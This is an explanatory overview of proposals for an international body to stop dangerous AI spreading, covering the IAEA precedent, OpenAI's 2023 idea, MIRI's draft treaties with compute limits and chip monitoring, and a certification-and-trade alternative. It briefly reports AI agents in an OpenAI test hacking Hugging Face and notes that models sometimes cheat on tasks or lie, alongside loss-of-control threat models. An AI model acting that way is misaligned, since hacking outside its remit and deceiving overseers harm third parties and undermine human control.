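# Proposals for an International Body to Stop the Spread of Dangerous AI, and the Obstacles to Creating One

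## What a non-proliferation body is and why one is proposed for AI

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from those who don't yet have it, while disarmament limits those who already do. A non-proliferation body is an international organisation through which states try to prevent that spread, usually by admitting inspectors who work for no single government. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which has promoted peaceful nuclear energy and inspected nuclear sites since 1957. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar role, but it verifies compliance with a treaty that bans chemical weapons for every member, so its work is disarmament as much as non-proliferation.

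Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, company leaders and heads of government have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence. Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, no such body exists. The proposals rely so heavily on the nuclear example that they are hard to follow without some knowledge of how nuclear non-proliferation works.

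### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text is available from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states, which are all the other parties.

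States without nuclear weapons take on the heavier duties. Under Article II, they promise not to make or acquire such weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the IAEA's term for the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. (AI companies use the word differently, to mean a model's safety features.) These safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere.

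In return, they get access to nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament talks. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. This duty to negotiate has no deadline, and inspections under Article III do not cover it, so the disarmament half of the bargain is much weaker than the non-proliferation half.

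The nuclear-weapon states also promise, in Article I, not to hand over weapons or help anyone else build them. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. A government that wants reactor fuel therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows any party to leave. The party must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk, but it decides for itself whether such events have occurred.

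### What the IAEA does and what it cannot do

The IAEA is older than the NPT. Governments opened the IAEA Statute for signature in October 1956, and the agency's first stated objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency encourages research, trains scientists and can arrange supplies of material and equipment. Under the Statute alone, safeguards cover only projects that the agency assists and activities that states ask it to cover. The NPT later made these largely voluntary safeguards an obligation for every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined. An AI agency and an AI treaty could likewise be created at different times, although people often discuss them as one thing.

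The part of the agency's work that interests people in AI is verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Where safeguards apply, the Statute lets the agency examine a facility's design, demand operating records and send inspectors. Inspectors must have access "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for nuclear material. The host government may insist on escorting the inspectors, provided this does not delay them.

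An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an analysis of the procedure, divides the Board's response into steps, some of which the Board can take at the same time. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach. It also reports the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace and security.

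If the state still does not comply, the agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. These penalties would do little to deter a government that needs no assistance and has decided to build a bomb. The Statute also requires the agency to respect states' sovereignty, meaning their authority to decide matters on their own territory without outside control. Stronger measures, such as sanctions, are left to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. The IAEA cannot even compel a state to let its inspectors stay. A 2019 United Nations record describes the agency monitoring North Korea's programme partly by satellite, more than ten years after the country expelled its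 inspectors.

The IAEA's main role is to detect and report cheating, though it also promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It makes cheating riskier by making discovery more likely, but it leaves the response to governments. Anyone who proposes "an IAEA for AI" to stop a determined state is therefore asking for more than the IAEA can do.

### The dangers people cite

Misuse is the danger that most resembles the nuclear case. A capable model might help terrorists make a pathogen, or help criminals or a hostile government hack into hospitals, banks and power grids. The other danger is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they can't stop it. In June 2026 a scientific panel set up by the UN warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, either by itself or in the hands of people who mean harm, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*,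 a summary from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

The cyber danger is easier to document than the biological one. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, wrote that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, but the admission came from OpenAI. Diplomats have tended to speak more generally about biology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that military AI was within reach of armed groups as well as states and could amplify risks in cyberspace and the life sciences (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

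Loss of control was mostly a theoretical worry when the proposals began, but by September 2026 the UN panel could cite an incident. During an OpenAI test that summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". This account comes from a *Statement* by Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter controls. The incident was far from catastrophic, but it shows agents doing harm outside the company that was testing them.

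These two dangers call for different kinds of body. Non-proliferation in the strict sense, which lets a few careful holders keep the technology and stops others from getting it, makes sense as a response to misuse. It makes less sense for loss of control, because the first holder may be as dangerous as the tenth. The Hugging Face incident began in a test by one of the most advanced developers in the world, so a rule that only stops newcomers would not have prevented it. Much of the disagreement about what an AI body should do comes from people having different dangers in mind.

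### What an AI body might control

An inspection body has to choose what to inspect. For nuclear weapons, the obvious choices are plutonium and enriched uranium, because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. AI has no single equivalent, so proposals generally choose from chips, training runs, model weights and research knowledge.

Chips come first in the AI supply chain. Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. An international body could register who owns these chips or place conditions on their sale.

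A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working model. Engineers measure it by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is also a rough measure of the model's power. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 17 days. These figures are illustrative, but people hope to police training because a job of that size occupies a building and draws a lot of electricity.

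Training a model produces its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Weights are files that can be copied, so they spread far more easily than uranium. A non-proliferation body might therefore set security standards to prevent theft, or restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Research knowledge is the hardest to control, because it is in published papers and people's heads. The nuclear precedent gives less support here than one might expect. The NPT bars help with weapons but otherwise provides for more exchange of scientific information. It can do both because reactor programmes can be distinguished from bomb programmes, although the line between them is contested. With a general-purpose model, the same research may serve both medicine and attacks, so a body that restricted AI research would also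 restrict much that nobody objects to.

### How the idea began in 2023

The comparison with the IAEA entered public debate largely through OpenAI, a company that the proposed body would regulate. On 22 May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains, and wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to go beyond that.

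They proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow, before any agency existed. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

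The authority OpenAI proposed would in several ways be stronger than the IAEA. The IAEA checks that states have not diverted nuclear material but does not decide whether they may switch on a reactor, whereas OpenAI's authority could hold back the deployment of an AI system. The plan also has no equivalent of the NPT's division by date, since its threshold would apply to today's leaders as well as newcomers. However, it would let the leaders go on building. Altman and his co-authors argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it wrong.

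Guterres took up the idea three weeks later. At a press conference on 12 June 2023, he said that AI's own developers had declared it a threat on a par with nuclear war and that "we must take those warnings seriously", according to UNifeed's *UN / GUTERRES INFORMATION INTEGRITY* (2023). He said he was favourable to an AI agency similar to the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", as quoted by MalaysiaNow (2023). VOA's report of the same remarks gave the number of member states as 193. Guterres also announced an advisory body, which he could set up himself.

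### What exists in December 2026

Member states have not created the agency, but they do have new places to discuss AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and Guterres described its job in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) as closing the knowledge gap and assessing AI's real impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and gives every country a voice, but neither it nor the panel conducts inspections.

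The closest thing to a new international agency is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which originated in China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it in Shanghai. Its aims include making AI safe, but the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as common technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source AI. These functions resemble the IAEA's promotional work without its safeguards, and supporting open-source AI would, if anything, help models spread.

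Calls for firmer measures have continued. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, appealed to the precedents of nuclear weapons and infectious disease. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency would provide that oversight, which he was still seeking three and a half years after his first remarks. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reporting these is a typical confidence-building measure, a limited step that reduces suspicion before or without a binding treaty.

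There are four main positions on how governments should respond to dangerous AI. Some people want a treaty body that bans it everywhere. Others want an agency that certifies states and restricts trade with uncertified ones. A more cautious group wants states to agree on the risks first and build the body later, while its opponents would leave control with states. These groups disagree about whether anyone can keep dangerous AI from spreading, whether states must agree on the danger before they can trust one another, what sovereignty states would give up and to whom, and whether rivals can check each other's compliance.

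## The case for a treaty body that bans dangerous AI everywhere

Supporters of a worldwide ban worry most about loss of control, and they think ordinary non-proliferation is not strict enough for that danger. The NPT gets credit for keeping down the number of states with nuclear weapons, although four are outside it: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such partial success would not be enough for AI. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In their view, one superintelligence built anywhere outside an agreement would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If so, nobody can safely have one,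 and the ban must also bind those who now lead in AI.

Their belief that nobody could control such a system comes from how developers make AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of weights until it performs well, rather than programming its goals, and nobody can reliably identify a goal in those weights or set one by hand. Scher and colleagues add that companies still fail at easier versions of the problem, since users can talk models out of their restrictions and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. Companies would face the harder version when people could no longer recover from a mistake.

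In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The drafters think a 10% chance is more than enough to justify a ban, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader who puts the chance at one in a million has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

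A ban would also have to cover every country. The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In September 2026 US lawmakers unveiled a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but an American law would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments in general to act before another "warning shot".

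Rivals might accept a universal ban because none of them would gain from building superintelligence first. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters said that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its builder along with everyone else. This argument would not persuade a government that expects to control a superintelligence, because that government would see enormous military and economic benefits in building it.

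The best-known case for a treaty banning dangerous AI is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims and points out that two of them get much less support than the rest: that a treaty is the best remedy, and that states must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues provide some of the missing support. They argue that a licensing body would have no standard to license against because regulators know no better than companies how to make a superintelligence safe. Waiting would also make a treaty harder to enforce, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the treaty must control running models as well as training them, which takes far more intrusive inspection.

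### From a compute cap to a full agreement

Two years earlier, Miotti (2023) had put the idea into a treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written with Akash Wasil. It uses training compute as a proxy for danger and sets two thresholds. Above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between that and the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, each state would regulate its own developers, for instance by requiring outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

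The 2023 text provides very few ways to enforce these promises. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that could verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control powerful AI. The text sets no penalties. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two small countries could have brought it into force without binding any major developer.

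Two draft agreements from 2025 include the agency in their text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the other, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. The drafts set the same compute limits and share much of their wording, but they give power to different people. The November draft is more developed and has fifteen articles.

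### What the November 2025 draft forbids

Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and not to permit anything that "materially" advances toward it. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against its development in states outside the treaty. Article I of the NPT contains no such duty.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the training limits therefore matter more than the definition.

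The numbers work as follows under Articles II and IV.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, no party may conduct or allow a training run.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, no party may conduct or allow post-training, which means further training of a finished model, including any model that predates the agreement.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, disclose the code and allow supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may only use techniques on an approved list.
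- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The agreement's technical body can grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The upper limit was already below the state of the art when the drafters chose it. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The drafters wanted a margin because better algorithms would produce more capable models with the same computation by the time any agreement took effect. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its parties to scrap warships they already had.

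Limiting capability directly would be more sensible, and the drafters would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is a crude measure, but officials can calculate it in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also favours compute as the trigger, arguing that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for.

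### Chips and research

Articles V to VII require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Parties have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters and to submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which they must update at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Owners keep their hardware and can still use it for permitted work, often remotely.

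The figure of 16 fits the training limits. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could not easily complete a forbidden run. But such small clusters would be hard to find. Under the drafters' timetable in an appendix, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day but the smallest ones only in the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in Article V.

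Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Inspectors would also check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, using methods that range from cameras to repeating declared computations. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Article VIII restricts research, which the 2023 treaty did not. The drafters say they dislike this restriction but see no way to avoid it, since a cap on compute achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less compute. The article covers methods that would bring general-purpose models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute they need. It also covers training spread across unmonitored sites and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips.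 The technical body would sort this research into a "controlled" class, which governments monitor, and a "prohibited" class, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Under Article IX, each state sets up an agency with power to impose penalties, and American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

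The book's treaty went further, restricting any improvement in the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also suggested tracking researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The November version is easier to defend in a free society, but it would require officials to judge when an improvement is "significant". In a follow-up post, MIRI conceded that it did not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research.

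### Who would run the agreement

The biggest change between the two 2025 drafts is in who controls the agency. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency that looks much like the OPCW. Every party has one vote in a conference, and a 15-member council takes most decisions by majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's seats, and elected states hold the other ten.

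Article III of the November draft replaces this with an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. They act only by consensus, and either can veto the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The head of that body may tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the agreement for all members, whereas under the book's treaty a single objecting state could block an amendment.

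Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions fast. They also expect neither government to trust an international body's word about the other, so their technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. The book's agency would instead keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

This arrangement lets China or the United States block inspections on its own territory. Under Article X, any party may request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's call, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, and the text does not bar the suspected state from taking part in the decision. A majority on the book's 15-member council could have overruled either country.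 The November draft relies instead on each side's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom parties must offer asylum.

### States that stay outside, and states that leave

Only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Governments that join can keep using chips under inspection. Exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a "presumption of denial", so a government that refuses to join loses its supply.

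MIRI explained its reasoning in another post in November 2025. Countries outside the coalition could do harm without building a superintelligence themselves, by attracting researchers, hosting secret projects for member states, or improving algorithms until smaller clusters became dangerous. MIRI suggests rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computers and help with costs for poorer countries, and penalties for staying out, such as import bans on AI services. It expects that denying outsiders chips would work because a handful of companies in a few countries make the essential equipment. Chips also wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink.

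Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. The drafters point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, and they propose something similar. Armed groups and criminals cannot join the treaty. When a reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring unemployed AI researchers and buying up surplus chips, MIRI called the problem "non-trivial". It answered that chips would keep their legal uses, so there would be fewer surplus ones, and that governments would pursue smugglers and recruiters as they do with other weapons of mass destruction.

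The plan also offers little if the United States and China refuse to start it. A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong tries to address that case with a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept verification rules like those in the MIRI draft.

Enforcement under Article XI begins with a complaint, which the accused state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Council then finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and it can call for sanctions. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facilities. A single government could therefore act on its own judgement, without waiting for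 the UN Security Council. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other measures must come first. The attacker must publicly state its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory. The treaty's own Council reviews the action afterwards.

Article XV lets a state leave on 12 months' notice, compared with six months in the 2023 draft and three in the NPT. During that year the state must hand over or disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it remains subject to Protective Actions. These rules are meant to stop a state from leaving with the means to build dangerous AI, as North Korea quit the NPT and then built its bomb. They would be hard to enforce against the two founders, the United States and China, because if one left and kept its chips, only the other could do much about it.

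### One training run under three drafts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is slightly more than the drafters' figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. All three drafts ban the run because it uses about six times the compute limit. On the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, the run would take about a week on 10,000 H100s and more than twelve years on an undeclared cluster of 16. To stay within 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer could either cut the data to about 2.4 trillion tokens or shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters. Under the 2025 drafts, either version would still need advance reporting and review.

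The drafts part ways if the model already exists.

| | Miotti, 2023 | If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Same model, if it already exists | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to run on monitored chips | Legal to run on monitored chips |
| Limit on training it further | Not applicable | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
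| Where oversight of new runs begins | 10²¹ FLOP, by national regulators | 10²² FLOP; 30 days' silence from the agency counts as approval | 10²² FLOP; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |

The 2025 drafts would let the owner train the existing model on roughly another 240 billion tokens, less than 2% of the original data, while the 2023 draft would require the owner to get rid of it. The 2023 rule would have outlawed GPT-4, which passed 10²⁵ FLOP and was already in wide use. The 2025 drafts dropped this requirement partly because people had already downloaded the weights of many existing models, though there was still hope of preventing large modifications.

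The 2025 drafts also close a loophole in the 2023 text, which counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a lawyer could argue that those operations don't count. The 2025 drafts count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Thresholds go out of date

Any fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce abilities that had required 81 times as much compute at the start. To keep those abilities out of reach, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 10²² FLOP and reduce the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. It would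 then cover ordinary computers. The pace may be even faster. A MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggests that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability someone else has already reached, might be about 60-fold a year.

All the drafts provide for revising the threshold. The 2023 treaty has a yearly conference, and the November draft has emergency powers and a programme of tests on newly trained models (Article XIII). Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower the threshold when a model matches earlier scores on a broad set of tests with less compute. These procedures would help for a while, but regulators cannot keep lowering the threshold once it reaches home computers.

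In the long run, the plan therefore depends mostly on the research ban, which is its least finished part. MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so limits on chips would not have stopped them. MIRI responds that few people can do this research. It counts roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies and guesses that only a few hundred are critical, few enough for governments to watch. MIRI was relying on its judgement in late 2025 that humans did the research that mattered. AI systems have since taken on more of that research, which MIRI had already warned would make verification harder.

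### A ban gives up benefits

The drafters accept that their plan would forgo useful AI abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Their main reply is that the world would keep the AI it already has. Companies could go on selling access to existing models, and developers could build specialised systems for medicine or industry.

This fairly answers the charge that they want to abolish AI, but it understates the loss. The general-purpose improvements that worry the drafters also make models better at science and medicine, and Article VIII would block research into more efficient chips that could make even permitted models cheaper to run. The halt could last for decades. The drafters would lift it after researchers had years of success controlling AI and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, but they leave the exact conditions open. Since amendments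 need consensus on the Council, either founding government could keep the ban in place after the other thought it safe to proceed.

Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters concede this risk but argue that the present course is worse, because a controllable superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people.

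### Coercing outsiders could start a war

A treaty that authorises air strikes on data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which did acquire them, the drafters cite only sanctions, which they admit failed. Parties would promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country outside the treaty whose data centre had been attacked. The draft's legal basis is also doubtful, because it relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack.

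MIRI replies that the risk of war exists with or without a treaty. A state that believed a rival was about to build something lethal to everyone might attack anyway, and some strategists expect sabotage if there is no agreement. The draft treaty gives such a state other options to try first, including inspections and a dispute procedure. Scher and colleagues add that spelling out when force is allowed strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to identify.

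How convincing this argument is depends on which governments already believe in the danger. Clear rules might well prevent a panicked strike among those that do, but among those that don't, the treaty would license attacks that nobody had been planning. MIRI expects convinced leaders to tell holdouts to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, even at the risk of military retaliation. The post calls the resulting inspections "verification at gunpoint".

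The drafters acknowledged that no major government was close to that level of conviction at the time. MIRI therefore describes a slower route. The United States and China would first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would begin only after that.

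## The case for an agency that certifies states and restricts trade with the rest

Governments already enforce safety rules in aviation and shipping by threatening to restrict access to their markets, which is a milder threat than an air strike. Several proposals would do the same for AI. Companies could keep building more capable models as long as their governments supervised them to a common standard, and countries that fell short would have trouble selling AI products or buying chips. The strongest argument for this approach is that governments could join for ordinary commercial reasons, without first accepting that AI might kill everyone. It also requires less of them than the ban treaties do. International auditors would examine how a government supervises its AI companies, and would mostly leave the companies themselves to national regulators.

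### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions (in practice, countries). Most of the twelve co-authors are academics or policy researchers, though two worked at Microsoft, which the rules would cover. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name for a proposed body that would start as a forum for policy debate, because governments would not yet agree to give it binding powers. The 2023 plan avoids that obstacle by leaving enforcement to each country's own trade law.

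The plan covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development took place, and thought military agreements would take longer.

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators. In the proposal's example, each country would license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A developer would tell its regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs. The ban treaties prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but under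 this proposal a developer could apply for a licence to do so.

The IAIO would then certify each country that had written the standards into law and had a regulator able to enforce them. Researchers already grade countries more roughly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, sorts them into tiers partly by whether they have rules for AI agents and have acted on them. IAIO certification would differ because other governments would base trade decisions on it. A country too small or poor to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

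Trager and colleagues propose keeping international inspectors away from the leading companies, because someone who learned how a top developer trains its models could leak the method to a rival. National regulators would instead act as a "firewall" between the companies and the IAIO. The IAIO might still need some secret information, however. It would have to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improved, and it could do so accurately only if somebody disclosed the improvements. A leading company's government might prefer not to disclose them. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, which lets only a few staff see intelligence that governments share with it, but they do not expect this to solve the problem fully.

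### Closing markets to uncertified countries

Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, if engineers designed a car with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country, certified countries could refuse the car wherever it was built. Carmakers would then have a reason to drop AI suppliers there. But a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which model helped to design it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

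Certified countries would stop selling chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. Certification would probably be required to buy these products but not enough on its own, since governments could still refuse to sell to a certified rival for other reasons.

To get countries to enforce the penalties, the IAIO could require each one to write both sets of restrictions into its own law before certifying it. International agreements often fail because each government would rather let another bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that declined to enforce the restrictions would risk losing its own certification. But the rule also makes the agreement fragile. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow until little of the agreement remained.

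The bans would also have to be lawful. World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, provided they aren't disguised protectionism. WTO panels apply a "necessity test", weighing how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it blocks and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think bans based on agreed international standards would probably pass, as long as they actually reduce the risks from AI. This may be hard to prove for a danger that has not yet materialised.

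### Planes, ships and banks

The model comes from three organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits governments and has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that breaks key standards.

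The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses how well countries fight money laundering and the funding of terrorism. It looks at 11 practical outcomes as well as each country's laws, and puts weak performers on a "black" or "grey" list. Even countries that are not full members often adopt its standards.

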